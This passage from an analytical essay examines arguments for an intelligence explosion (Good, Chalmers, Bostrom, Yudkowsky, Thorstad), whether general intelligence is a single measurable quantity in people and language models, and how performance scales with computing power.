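| 1 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 115 | 120 | 121 |
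| 10 | just under 120 | 200 | 259 |
| 50 | just under 120 | 600 | 11,739 |

Gains that halve each generation, such as 10, 5 and 2.5, never total more than 20. Gains of a fixed size eventually pass any level, while gains of 10% multiply the starting level by about 117 in 50 generations. Some shrinking gains also add up without limit. If the first gain were 10, the second a half of the first, the third a third of the first and so on, the total would eventually pass any level, but going from 100 to 200 would take more than 12,000 generations.

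Chalmers also considers a version in which δ is a ratio, so that growth is exponential per generation. He uses it to answer someone who accepts every step but doubts that any number of fixed steps adds up to the gap between a human and AI++. If human intelligence is 100 and AI++ is 100 times that, gains of 10% per generation reach AI++ in 49 generations, while fixed gains of 10 take 990.

All of this presupposes a scale on which "10 more" or "10% more" means something. Chalmers concedes that if his argument works on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on some other, such as a logarithmic one. Taking logarithms turns constant percentage gains into fixed gains, and fixed gains into shrinking ones. He therefore restricts the argument to scales that agree reasonably well with ordinary judgments of intelligence. (He also has a version that replaces intelligence with narrower abilities such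 as programming.)

### What "within decades" adds

Someone could accept the whole sequence of machines and still expect it to take ten thousand years. Chalmers's claim that AI++ will come within decades of AI+ is therefore an additional assumption about generation time, the time one turn of the loop takes. If "within decades" means 30 years, the 49 generations of 10% can take about seven months each, while the 990 generations of fixed gains would have to take 11 days each.

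Growth per generation can differ greatly from growth per year. If each machine is 10% more intelligent than the last but takes 10% longer to build, intelligence grows linearly in calendar time. If the gain per generation is fixed but each generation takes half as long as the last, as in the speed explosion, intelligence passes every finite level by a certain date.

A linear rise from the human level to 100 times that level in 30 years would also be very fast. Machines would gain 3.3 times human intelligence every year. After 15 years they would be at about 50 times the human level, while an exponential path with the same start and end points would be at only 10. The percentage growth rate of the linear rise would fall from 330% in the first year to about 3% in the last. If an intelligence explosion is simply a rapid rise far past the human level, this linear rise would be one.

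Chalmers supports the short generation time by assuming that AI+ will run on hardware much faster than the human brain. This requires the hardware to be fast when AI+ arrives, but not to keep improving. In one of his examples, each generation of the speed explosion also brings a 10% gain in intelligence. After ten generations, which take just under four calendar years, the machines are 1,024 times as fast but only 2.6 times as intelligent, so nearly all the acceleration comes from speed.

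MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, a response to the computer scientist Ernest Davis, calculates that scientists who thought a million times faster than people could make about 115 years of intellectual progress in an hour. But it acknowledges that the speed of thought would matter much less if a discovery first required building a huge particle accelerator. AI research has similar delays if researchers have to build chips or wait for experiments. Whether generations of AI could follow one another in weeks or months depends on how much of the work is thinking, and neither Good's argument nor the proportionality thesis establishes how much is.

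### Evidence for the proportionality thesis

Chalmers thinks that a 10% increase in intelligence would probably lead to breakthroughs that make the next increase larger than 10%. As evidence, he suggests that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average human is fairly small, yet Turing could design a computer and the average human could design nothing of importance.

Thorstad objects that this example describes a single moment, while the thesis has to hold over many generations. He also objects that Turing worked at the beginning of computing, before anyone had made the easiest discoveries, when diminishing returns were least likely to show. A skeptic can agree that progress was more than proportionate in Turing's day and still expect it to slow down.

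The second objection is that Chalmers switches between intelligence and the ability to design machines. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and yet much worse at designing computers. Talking only about design ability doesn't fix the example, because it isn't clear that Turing's machines could design anything themselves. Turing's achievements are also a good reason to think the difference between him and an average person was large, not small.

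Both objections succeed, so the example gives very little support to the proportionality thesis, though they do not show that the thesis is false. Chalmers also needs less than the unrestricted claim that Thorstad quotes. His argument requires the thesis to hold only for a certain type of AI system, and only for enough steps to reach AI++, which might be a hundred. But a single comparison from the 1930s and 1940s is little evidence that the thesis holds for even a hundred steps.

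A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences offered a parody that shows the same weakness. Suppose we trained a "superteacher" who surpassed every existing teacher. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so the superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Chalmers answers that the proportionality thesis may well be false for teaching, because a teacher who is 10% better does not necessarily produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and because the brain has limited capacity. AI design may differ in these respects, but this has to be shown from facts about AI design, since the two arguments have the same form.

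Chalmers was disappointed that none of the commentators on his article had focused on the proportionality thesis, and he thought the success of his argument might depend largely on it. His fallback was that even if machines can't become much more intelligent than people, hundreds of somewhat superhuman AIs running at enormous speed might do in a second what the Manhattan Project did in five years. He compared the gap between such a system and us to the gap between a human and a dog, though this would be an explosion in speed and numbers more than in intelligence.

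### Bostrom's equation

In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2014) starts his analysis at the point where a machine reaches the human level. He asks how long it would then take to become vastly more intelligent than all of humanity combined. He calls this takeoff slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes, hours or days. He considers a slow takeoff improbable, which is compatible with thinking that human-level AI is still a long way off.

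Bostrom admits that nothing like a fast or moderate takeoff has ever happened. The closest parallels are the agricultural and industrial revolutions, which took decades at the very least, so he puts the historical base rate at zero. Far from extending a trend, he predicts a break with the record. He describes what would have to happen with this equation:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

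Optimization power is the design effort that goes into improving a system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. It can rise as designers use up the easy improvements, but it can also fall. Bostrom compares this to a jigsaw puzzle, where the corners and edges are easy, the next pieces are harder, and the last ones are easy again because few places are left. He calls the equation "merely qualitative" until someone specifies how to measure these quantities.

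The feedback loop arises because the system can supply some of the optimization power that improves it. People do most of the work at first, but after a point Bostrom calls the crossover, the system contributes more to its own improvement than they do. Suppose that the system does all the work and that its optimization power is proportional to its intelligence. The shape of the growth curve still depends on how recalcitrance changes. If recalcitrance is constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance is inversely proportional to intelligence, growth is hyperbolic. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the two effects cancel and growth is linear.

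Bostrom's best-known example is the hyperbolic case. He supposes that before the crossover, people put in a constant effort c and the system doubles in capacity every 18 months. With constant effort, this means that recalcitrance falls as 1/I. At the crossover the system begins to add its own effort, I, to theirs:

dI/dt = (c + I)/(1/I) = (c + I)I

If the system's effort equals the human effort at that moment, total effort has just doubled, and the solution is

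I/(I + c) = ½e^(ct)

This gives the figures quoted earlier, in which the curve doubles in 7.5 months and reaches infinity at 18 months. Only the thousandfold rise at 17.9 months is rounded. The curve is then at about 260 times its starting level, and it reaches 1,000 times about two days later.

Bostrom does use a past trend to support his assumptions. He says that a doubling every 18 months at roughly constant effort would be in line with Moore's law combined with advances in software. Thorstad replies that a doubling of hardware is not a doubling of intelligence, and that effort was not constant, since keeping Moore's law going took about 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. He concludes that recalcitrance has been rising, which in Bostrom's model would not even give exponential growth.

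MIRI answers a related criticism by noting that Bostrom called his equations "intended for illustration only". Bostrom also said that recalcitrance would change as a system approached the physical limits of information processing, if not sooner, so he did not expect the infinity that the equations produce. This is a fair defense of the equations. But if the example is only an illustration, the 18-month figure is not evidence for a takeoff of that length, and Bostrom needs another argument that recalcitrance would be low.

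Bostrom gives five reasons for thinking so. Once engineers had emulated one human brain, they could quickly simplify the emulation or copy other brains. An AI could absorb a library of information, or run on more and faster hardware. A weak system might be one insight away from superintelligence, or might improve rapidly once it relied on general reasoning. Thorstad finds the first three reasons plausible but too limited to sustain an explosion. He thinks the last two restate what Bostrom is supposed to prove.

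A reader in the online discussion *Superintelligence 6: Intelligence Explosion Kinetics* also thought the case for low recalcitrance was weak, because unused hardware and unread information can each boost a system only once, and AI developers had probably used up much of both already. On this reading, Bostrom's argument depends on an enormous increase in optimization power. That seems to me a correct reading of the equation only if the argument also depends on reaching the crossover, the point where a system's own work takes over. A single boost could not sustain rapid growth, but it might carry a system to that point.

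### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

In 2013 Yudkowsky tried to put Good's argument in economic terms. Thinking can produce more computers, faster computers and better algorithms, which make more thinking possible. He used the term "returns on cognitive reinvestment" for how much additional thinking a given amount of thinking produces when developers put all of it back into making better minds.

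The earlier comparison with a nuclear chain reaction gives a way to state the condition. Let k be the average number of further improvements, each of similar size, that one improvement makes possible. If k is below 1, the process dies out after a single improvement has led to a total of 1/(1 − k) improvements, including itself, which is 2 when k is 0.5 and 10 when k is 0.9. If k is 1, every generation gains the same amount. If k is above 1, the gains grow exponentially from one generation to the next. The three sequences in the table above correspond to k values of 0.5, 1 and 1.1.

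The chain-reaction version therefore requires more than Chalmers's formal step, which holds with k equal to 1, but it does not require past growth to have been exponential. Until now, human researchers, whose brains have hardly changed, have done the research, so k could have been low throughout history and still become high once machines can improve the researchers themselves.

Yudkowsky discussed human evolution, Moore's law and the progress of chess programs as evidence about how results respond to effort, which a graph of results over time doesn't show. He wanted each side to write down the returns it assumed and say which observations would refute those assumptions.

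If chip speed has doubled every two years, its historical graph is the same exponential whether the research team stayed the same size, doubled or quadrupled with each doubling in speed. But the three cases differ in what would happen if a fixed number of artificial researchers ran on the chips they designed. If a team of constant size had been enough, each doubling would take them half as long as the last, as in the speed explosion. If the team had to double each time, they would only keep up the old pace. If it had to quadruple, each doubling would take them twice as long as the one before.

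### Thorstad's burden of proof

Thorstad defines the singularity hypothesis as the claim that the general intelligence of artificial agents will go through a sustained period of accelerating growth, causing a discontinuity in human history. He says the growth would be exponential or even hyperbolic, and would continue until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. For the sake of argument, he grants that general intelligence is a coherent concept and that machines may approach the human level.

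He argues that this is an extraordinary claim and needs extraordinary evidence. By "extraordinary" he means that the claim deserves a low probability before we look at the specific arguments for it (a low prior). It isn't enough to show that such growth is physically possible, or that a few considerations point towards it. If the prior is 1%, raising it to 50% takes evidence that is 99 times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. If the prior is 10%, evidence nine times as likely is enough. This rule is hard to dispute, but it doesn't determine which prior to start from.

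In the abstract of the working paper, Thorstad called the growth assumptions "scientifically implausible", while in the published article he calls them undersupported. The second wording fits his treatment of Chalmers and Bostrom better, because faults in two arguments for a claim don't show that it is false. He still describes the hypothesis as improbable in the article and says that its falsity should be uncontroversial, but he bases this on his other reasons for expecting growth to slow, such as the increasing difficulty of research.

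Thorstad's definition is also narrower than the conclusion of Chalmers's argument. If machines improved from AI+ to AI++ in equal steps over 30 years, they would confirm Chalmers's third premise but not fit Thorstad's definition, because their growth would not accelerate. *CS 2881r Week 6: Recursive Self-Improvement*, a course post that measures intelligence by the length of the tasks an AI can complete, likewise lists linear growth first among the possible growth patterns.

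This weakens Thorstad's claim about what the hypothesis assumes more than it weakens his demand for evidence. A hundredfold rise in 30 years would be extraordinary even if growth were linear. Chalmers would still have to explain why the steps do not shrink and why they come so quickly, and his Turing example explains neither.

### Replies to Thorstad

One critic argued in an online discussion that Thorstad merges the hypothesis of a sudden takeoff with that of a slower one in which growth is still hyperbolic. The reply was that the paper is about the technological singularity, not a speed-up of the economy, and that growth at a higher but constant rate isn't accelerating. That is a useful correction for people who call any fast economic growth a singularity, but it doesn't fully answer the criticism, because hyperbolic growth does accelerate and can still be slow for decades. Reasons to doubt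 a takeoff within hours or months therefore don't automatically apply to one that takes thirty years.

The confusion comes partly from Thorstad's wording. His definition covers growth over any period, but he illustrates it with Bostrom's 18-month model and adds that even these numbers may be too conservative for a fast takeoff. Chalmers, his other main target, claimed only "within decades". However, Thorstad's objections to the Turing example do not depend on the speed of the takeoff, so they apply to the slower version too.

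In the comments under *Summary: Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, a digest of Thorstad's paper, one reader denied that accelerating growth is extraordinary, since Roodman's work suggests that world output has grown hyperbolically over the long run. Unlike Good's and Chalmers's arguments, this reply relies on a historical trend, so the recent slowdown is a problem for it. The reader admitted that hyperbolic growth in output would not by itself imply hyperbolic growth in intelligence, but thought a large rise in machine intelligence would be unsurprising if the economy did take off.

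The same reader thought that the best arguments do not rely on measuring intelligence. If AI research makes a year's worth of research labor cheaper quickly enough, total effective research could grow hyperbolically, even if each doubling of intelligence is harder than the last. This would not prove that any machine will be orders of magnitude more intelligent than a person, but it might matter just as much in practice, because machines would be doing orders of magnitude more intellectual work than people. Thorstad's definition excludes this argument, and his objections to Chalmers and Bostrom do not address it, although his general point about the difficulty of research still applies.

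Another reader asked why the growth has to be sustained if a few days of it might be enough. The reply was that brief acceleration would produce something like population growth between 1800 and 2000, which was impressive but hardly a break comparable to crossing the edge of a black hole. A few sudden leaps could also produce a break, but anyone who relies on them gives up the usual argument from recursive self-improvement. The reader objected that the break would come when humans were no longer the most intelligent agents and no longer controlled their future, whatever the growth rate did afterwards.

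Part of this disagreement disappears if "sustained" means a number of doublings rather than a number of years. A thousandfold rise is about ten doublings, whether they happen over ten days or twenty years. But the reader is right that a smaller rise could also end human control, and we can't work out how large it would have to be from the shape of the curve.

The table compares the growth that each argument requires with the evidence that a past trend could provide.

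| Argument | Quantity | Growth it requires | Is a past trend evidence for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | Calculations per second that money can buy | Fast exponential growth into the 2040s | Yes, directly |
| Good | Ability to design machines | Each machine better than its maker, at no stated rate | No |
| Chalmers | Intelligence of the newest system | At least a fixed gain per generation, and generations short enough to reach AI++ within decades | Only for the step from AI to AI+ |
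| Bostrom, general equation | Intelligence of the leading system | Optimization power high compared with recalcitrance until superintelligence | Yes, if the record includes research effort |
| Bostrom, 18-month example | Intelligence of the leading system | Hyperbolic growth | Yes, but only if intelligence doubled at constant effort |
| Yudkowsky | Thinking that goes back into better minds | More than one further improvement from each improvement | Yes, if the record includes research effort |
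| Cheaper research labor | Effective research by AI systems | Research output growing faster than the difficulty of progress | Yes, if the record includes research effort |
| Thorstad's singularity hypothesis | General intelligence of artificial agents | Sustained exponential or hyperbolic growth over orders of magnitude | Not without a reason to expect it to continue |

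## Is general intelligence a single quantity?

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and the same is true of AI models, so a single score can summarize much of the differences between people or between models. But such a score only ranks them. It has no true zero, so "twice as intelligent" has no meaning on this scale, and nobody has shown that it measures the amount of any one thing in a mind. This is a serious problem for the claim that general intelligence grows exponentially. It matters less for Good's argument, or for a version of Chalmers's that replaces intelligence with an ability to design AI systems.

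### The g factor in people

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that scores on very different mental tests correlate positively. For example, people with better verbal skills tend to have better memories and spatial skills. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) gives the average correlation between human tests as about 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly. Spearman explained these correlations by a single general intelligence, which he called g.

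Factor analysis is a way to find a few unobserved variables, called factors, that could have produced the correlations between test scores. If a single factor is the only thing connecting the tests, and each test correlates with it at λ, then any two tests will correlate at λ². An average correlation of 0.45 then implies that λ is about 0.67 and that the factor accounts for 45% of the variance, the spread in people's scores. Researchers usually find that it accounts for 40 to 50%. Principal component analysis, a related method, puts all the tests on the same scale and finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most from person to person. This sum is called the first component.

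The g factor ranks people reliably. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) notes that g scores from independently constructed sets of tests correlate at more than 0.95, and that g predicts educational attainment, job performance and health.

However, a robust ranking does not need a single mechanism behind it. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson proposed in 1916 that tests draw on overlapping samples of many small abilities. Suppose the mind has 1,000 independent abilities and each test uses a random 500 of them. Two tests will share about 250, which gives a correlation of 250/500, or 0.5. Factor analysis would then find a strong general factor even though no general ability exists. On another theory, mutualism, separate abilities help one another develop. For example, a good reader learns more mathematics from books. Krakauer therefore separates psychometric g, the statistical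 regularity, from psychological g, a single capacity that would explain it. Psychologists agree much more about psychometric g than about psychological g.

Factor analysis also describes only differences. If everyone recognized faces equally well, face recognition would contribute nothing to g, however much intelligence it required.

### The same methods applied to AI models

Researchers have applied these methods to large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. They use models in place of people, and in place of mental tests they use benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks.

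Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analyzed the scores of 29 language models on 27 tasks in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56, but three factors explained the scores better than one. They interpreted these factors as comprehension, language modeling (predicting the next word) and reasoning, which accounted for 33%, 31% and 17% of the variance. The statistical model fitted poorly, as they had expected with so few language models, but a second method better suited to small samples gave much the same three groups. The factors correlated with one another at between 0.22 and 0.51, so this result does not rule out a general factor above them. Many psychologists describe human abilities this way, with g above broad abilities such as reasoning and acquired knowledge.

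Ilić and Gignac had a much larger sample. They took the scores of 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and removed near-duplicates, leaving 591. The correlations between their 12 tests were all positive and averaged 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 66% of the variance. They had also expected four narrower factors but found only one, which combined knowledge and reading.

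Ilić and Gignac suggest that the general factor is stronger in AI models than in people partly because the tests are more reliable, since a model can answer thousands of questions without getting tired. The tests also covered a narrower range of abilities and included no spatial tasks. Ilić and Gignac avoid calling the factor intelligence because the models may only have expertise acquired in training.

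*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a 2025 analysis by the research organization Epoch AI, found a dominant general dimension and a smaller second one in benchmark scores. Models that scored high on the second dimension, as Anthropic's Claude models did, tended to be strong at long, many-step tasks and weak at vision and mathematics.

Krakauer collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. Only 19 of them had results on all five of his main benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. The first component explained 90% of the variance in these 19 models' scores.

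Krakauer argues that the general factor has since weakened. It explained 92% of the variance among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 77% among seven from the following six months. He attributes the fall to developers pursuing different designs and specializing. But with so few models in each group, a different selection might have given a different figure. He also saw signs of a possible second dimension, separating long chains of reasoning from recall, in four models released after September 2024. Four models were too few to test this, and no second component passed his statistical test in any of the larger groups.

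### Why models might share a factor

Language models' scores on different tests could correlate even if each test depended on a completely separate mechanism. Models differ enormously in size and in how much text and computing went into their training, and larger ones do better on most tests. Similarly, shoe size correlates with vocabulary among children of different ages, because both increase with age.

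Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between the general factor and a model's number of parameters, the numbers it learns in training. The three factors of Burnell and colleagues also rose with model size. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) argues that the main factor in such studies is often little more than a proxy for size. He makes the same criticism of Yangjun Ruan and colleagues (2024), who used principal component analysis to reduce benchmark scores to a few capability numbers and then used those numbers to predict results on other tasks. When Kearns modelled size as influencing capabilities, and capabilities as influencing scores, the dominant factor disappeared.

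A correlation of 0.54 between the number of parameters and the general factor leaves about 70% of the variation in that factor unexplained, so the number of parameters can't be the only cause. Models of the same size can also differ greatly in the amount and quality of the text they learned from.

Release dates might also create a common factor, because later models are better at nearly everything. Krakauer removed a straight-line time trend from each benchmark, and the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, so dates explain part of the factor but not most of it. Models released in the same month still differ in size. They also learn from overlapping internet text, and their developers aim for high scores on the same benchmarks. All of this could produce a general factor even if there is no general mechanism.

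Krakauer also concludes that models gain some abilities at the expense of others, because after he removed the general component, 7 of the 10 correlations between benchmarks were negative and the average was −0.24. But removing the component would produce an average of about −1/4 whether or not there are trade-offs, because with five tests of nearly equal weight, each model's remaining scores must add up to roughly zero. Competition mathematics still correlated positively with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with programming, which is more informative.

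His general score also shows why such measures can't establish exponential growth. On a scale from 0 to 100, GPT-3.5 Turbo gets 14 and OpenAI's later GPT-4 gets 58. Zero is the score of the weakest model in the sample, Llama 2 70B Chat, so these scores don't mean that GPT-4 is four times as intelligent. If the sample had included a model 50 points weaker than Llama, the two OpenAI models would have scored about 43 and 72, a ratio of 1.7.

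The reason abilities rise together matters for an intelligence explosion. If they rise together because developers enlarge the whole model, an AI system that works on improving only one ability may not improve the others. Burnell and colleagues report a possible example in models trained to follow instructions, which tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) but worse at language modeling (−0.50).

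### Kelly, Chollet and uneven abilities

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argued in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017) that intelligence has more than one dimension and that the phrase "smarter than humans" is therefore meaningless. Squirrels can remember where they buried thousands of acorns, which people can't, and calculators have long been better than people at arithmetic. Kelly expected many kinds of artificial mind, each better than people at some things and worse at others.

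Kelly is right that minds can't all be ranked on a single scale, but "smarter than humans" can still have a meaning. If one computer is faster than another and has more memory and storage, it is more powerful however we weigh the three. Similarly, a system that surpassed every person at every intellectual activity, which is how Good defined an ultraintelligent machine, would be smarter than humans even without a single measure of intelligence. Kelly's objection is stronger against claims about how much smarter a system is, and against rankings of systems that are ahead in some respects and behind in others.

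The AI researcher François Chollet argued in *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017) that intelligence is always specialized for a particular situation. A human brain is good at controlling a human body and living a human life but would probably do badly in the body of an octopus. Chollet also cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no problem-solving method beats random guessing on average across all possible problems. He added that most human intelligence is outside our brains, in language, books and tools, so a better brain would achieve little by itself.

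The theorem is correct, but most of the possible problems it covers have no pattern to find. A system could be hopeless at these and still be far better than people at physics or at designing AI. The point about books and tools is stronger, because it implies that raising a single system's ability might not proportionally raise what it achieves. But machines would not have to start from nothing, since they could use the same books and tools.

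In later work, which Krakauer cites, Chollet argued that benchmarks measure skill, and that developers can increase a model's skill with enough training data. If so, a general factor in benchmark scores could show how widely developers trained their models without showing how well those models would handle new kinds of problems. Ilić and Gignac have a similar concern about expertise.

Two commentators on Chalmers's article, Francis Heylighen and Chris Nunn, doubted that intelligence is only information processing. Heylighen emphasized the body, and Nunn emphasized culture. Chalmers answered that developers could give AI systems robotic bodies and contact with other intelligent systems, or simulate a brain together with its surroundings. This is a reasonable answer to the claim that machines will lack something essential, but it could slow the feedback loop, because generations of AI can't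 follow one another within days if each has to develop in a physical world and a society.

*A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), measures how uneven AI models' abilities are. It defines artificial general intelligence as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores models on ten abilities from a standard theory of human intelligence, each worth 10% of the total. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories.

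The total score depends on a choice to weight the parts of the test equally, and another system could reach the same total as GPT-5 with completely different strengths. GPT-5's score of 57% therefore does not mean that it had 57% of a person's intelligence. A rise from 27% to 57% shows only that marks on this test doubled.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett further objected that any measure of intelligence people devise will be so human-centered that it distorts what it is supposed to measure. Chalmers replied that a human-centered measure would still capture something people care about, so an explosion in it would matter enormously, and that the argument might also work with a less human-centered measure. This reply shows that the conclusion would be important, but it gives us no reason to trust growth rates on such a scale, because tests designed to compare people may be of little use for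 measuring systems far above human level.

### Chalmers's argument without intelligence

Chalmers anticipates the objection that there is no such thing as intelligence, and restates his argument with two capacities in place of intelligence. The first, G, is self-amplifying, meaning that systems with more G are at least proportionately better at creating systems that have G. The second, H, is any capacity we care about that increases along with G. In his example, G is programming ability and H is some specific reasoning ability.

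He also gives a formal version. Let G(a) be a positive number that measures how much G a system has, and let G′(a) be the highest value of G in any system that it can create. The argument has two premises:

1. We can create a system with more G than we have, and in the systems descended from us, any increase in G brings at least a proportionate increase in G′.
2. H passes any given level once G is high enough.

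Suppose people have a G of 100 and can create a system with 110. This system has 1.1 times our G, so by the first premise it has at least 1.1 times our G′. Since our G′ is at least 110, the system can create another with at least 121, which can create one with at least 133, and so on. G eventually passes every level, and by the second premise so does H. If H became superhuman only after G had increased a thousandfold, that would take 73 generations at this rate.

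Chalmers's original argument could work with a fixed gain per generation, but the version that replaces intelligence with a self-amplifying capacity assumes a fixed percentage gain in its first premise. That version therefore seems to require exponential growth across generations.

The requirement is weaker than it looks, though, because it depends on how we assign the numbers. Chalmers's definition requires at a minimum that a higher number mean a greater capacity. In the earlier sequence, each gain is half the last, so the machines never get past 120. If we instead score each machine as 20 divided by its distance from 120, the scores double from one machine to the next.

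| Generation | Original score | New score: 20/(120 − original score) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 |
| 1 | 110 | 2 |
| 2 | 115 | 4 |
| 3 | 117.5 | 8 |
| 10 | 119.98 | 1,024 |

The new score ranks the machines in the same order and doubles every generation, so it satisfies the first premise, even though the machines are the same ones as before. A suitable scale can make any endless series of improvements look exponential, however small they are.

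Chalmers mentions that one might also require the numbers to correspond to degrees of the capacity "in some formal or intuitive sense". The argument needs this requirement for both G and H. The most convincing choice of H would be something with units of its own, such as the number of open mathematical problems a system can solve. If that number stopped growing, it would still be flat however we scored programming ability.

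Even with good scales, H might not increase, a problem Chalmers calls a correlation obstacle. For example, programming ability could explode without any improvement in the ability to solve social problems, wage war or make peace. Chalmers replies that the connection between G and H needs to hold in only one type of system, which designers could then keep building. He adds that the designers don't need to have H themselves if they can create other systems that do. Skill at design probably won't make a system happy, for example, but it might help the system create happy ones.

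Chalmers regards the strength of these correlations as an open question. Factor analyses of AI models do not settle it, because people built those models and improved them in many ways at once. The correlations could be quite different in a series of systems that an AI designed to be better at designing AI.

The feedback loop requires only that machines get better at AI research, so Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, defines capability as the share of AI research tasks that AI can perform. Unlike IQ, this measure has a real zero. It also has a maximum of 100%, so it cannot grow exponentially for long, and the model tracks how quickly the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks. Other economic models track only the efficiency of AI systems, which, as Ord observes, avoids the question of how to measure intelligence.

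This reduces the problem but does not remove it. AI research includes choosing questions, writing code, running experiments and judging the results, and a system can be excellent at one of these and poor at another. Anyone arguing that the loop will speed up has to consider the abilities that improve most slowly, as well as the average.

### Can many weak minds equal a strong one?

Even if each mind had a definite amount of intelligence, we might not be able to add the amounts together. Test scores can't be added this way. Two people with IQs of 100 are not equivalent to one person with an IQ of 200. If IQ tests always set the world average at 100, the sum of everyone's IQ is 100 times the population and grows exactly as fast. General scores from a principal component analysis measure distance from the average, so they always sum to zero before any rescaling.

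Economists add researchers together in a standard model of how research produces ideas, which Charles Jones published in 1995. The model represents the whole research effort as one number, so a researcher who is ten times as productive as another counts as ten of the other. Tadepalli objects that this assumption implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, along with the idea that enough copies of a weak AI could replace a stronger one.

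Whether numbers can make up for ability depends on the task. A hundred students can label a hundred times as many images as one student can. For a hard problem that only one person has to solve, the result depends on each student's chances. If each has an independent chance of 1 in 1,000, a group of 3,000 has a 95% chance that at least one will succeed:

1 − 0.999^3000 ≈ 0.95

Three million students will do no better than three if the problem is beyond all of them. The group also has to recognize the right answer among thousands of wrong ones. This is easy when the answer is a mathematical proof that a computer can check, and much harder when it is a proposal about which line of research to pursue.

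Copies of a single AI model are less independent than students, because they have learned the same things and tend to make the same mistakes. The thousandth copy may therefore add very little to the chance of solving a hard problem. Copies have other advantages, such as the ability to share everything they find out. In Tadepalli's model, more copies help with the tasks that AI can already perform, while people still have to do the rest.

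Chalmers's machine that does in a second what the Manhattan Project did in five years seems to support the idea that minds can be added together. It amounts to hundreds of geniuses working about 160 million times faster, and from the outside it would look like a single superintelligence. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter had pointed out that greater speed is hard to separate from greater intelligence, and Chalmers agrees that the example shows this. He suggests distinguishing faster processing from better algorithms, and treating the choice of which counts as an increase in intelligence as a matter of definition.

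However, the example starts with geniuses. A group of first-year students thinking at the same speed might do as well as the geniuses, but only because students learn, and some of them would become physicists after enough study. Copies of a model that learned nothing from their work would produce work of the same standard, only much sooner.

For some tasks, a population of minds has a meaningful total intelligence, which doubles when the population doubles, but for others, what the population can do depends on its most capable member.

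## Does exponential growth in computing power bring exponential growth in intelligence?

Exponential growth in computing power has not brought proportional growth in what computers can do. In chess, weather forecasting and language modeling, each further improvement of the same size has usually required multiplying the computing power again. It is harder to say whether the resulting progress is linear or exponential, because the answer often depends on the scale of measurement, and intelligence has no agreed scale.

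### Thirty-three million times more intelligent?

Thorstad starts from Moore's law. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, an increase of about 33 million-fold, or 25 doublings in 50 years. If intelligence grew in proportion to hardware capacity, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent over that period. Thorstad expects many readers to find this implausible. He argues that anyone who accepts the claim has to explain what "intelligence" means in it, why more intelligence would bring a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent machines, and why an agent a few orders of magnitude above the average human would have godlike powers.

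This is a good argument against Kurzweil's sum for the 2040s, which equates calculations per second with intelligence. A program from 1972 would give the same answers on a chip from 2022, only sooner. But the argument counts only against the claim that intelligence is strictly proportional to hardware capacity. If intelligence rose with the square root of capacity, the machines of 2022 would be about 5,700 times as intelligent as those of 1972. If each doubling of capacity added a fixed amount of intelligence, they would have gained 25 times that amount.

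Thorstad makes the stronger claim that if intelligence grows sublinearly (less than proportionally) with computing power, then exponential growth in intelligence would require super-exponential growth in computing power. This is true if each doubling of computing power adds a fixed amount of intelligence, but not in general. The table shows how intelligence grows under three sublinear rules when computing power doubles every year.

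| Years | Computing power | Fixed gain of 1 per doubling | Square root of computing | Computing to the power 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 11 | 32 | 1.4 |
| 20 | about 1 million | 21 | 1,024 | 2 |
| 40 | about 1 trillion | 41 | about 1 million | 4 |

A fixed gain per doubling produces linear growth. The square root of computing power doubles every two years and its 0.05 power doubles every 20 years, so both grow exponentially. Raising an exponential to a fixed power between 0 and 1 gives another exponential with a lower growth rate. (Exponential growth can stay behind linear growth for a long time, and the last column stays below the linear one for more than 140 years.) Thorstad's conclusion therefore needs evidence that performance rises with the logarithm of computing power.

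### Five fields that used more and more computing

He takes that evidence from *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, in which Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) studied chess, the board game Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration. For each field, they gathered records of performance and of the computing power used, and estimated how much performance improved when computing power rose tenfold.

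| Field | Measure of performance | Growth in computing per year | Gain from ten times the computing | Variation that computing explains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo rating | 38% | 242 points | 88% |
| Go | Elo rating | 95% | 246 points | 49% |
| Weather | Error in three-day temperature forecasts | 51% | 0.33°F less error | 94% |
| Protein folding | Match with the real structure, from 0 to 100 | 145% | 6.7 points | 87% |
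| Oil exploration | BP's success rate in offshore exploratory drilling | 70% | 43 percentage points | 85% |

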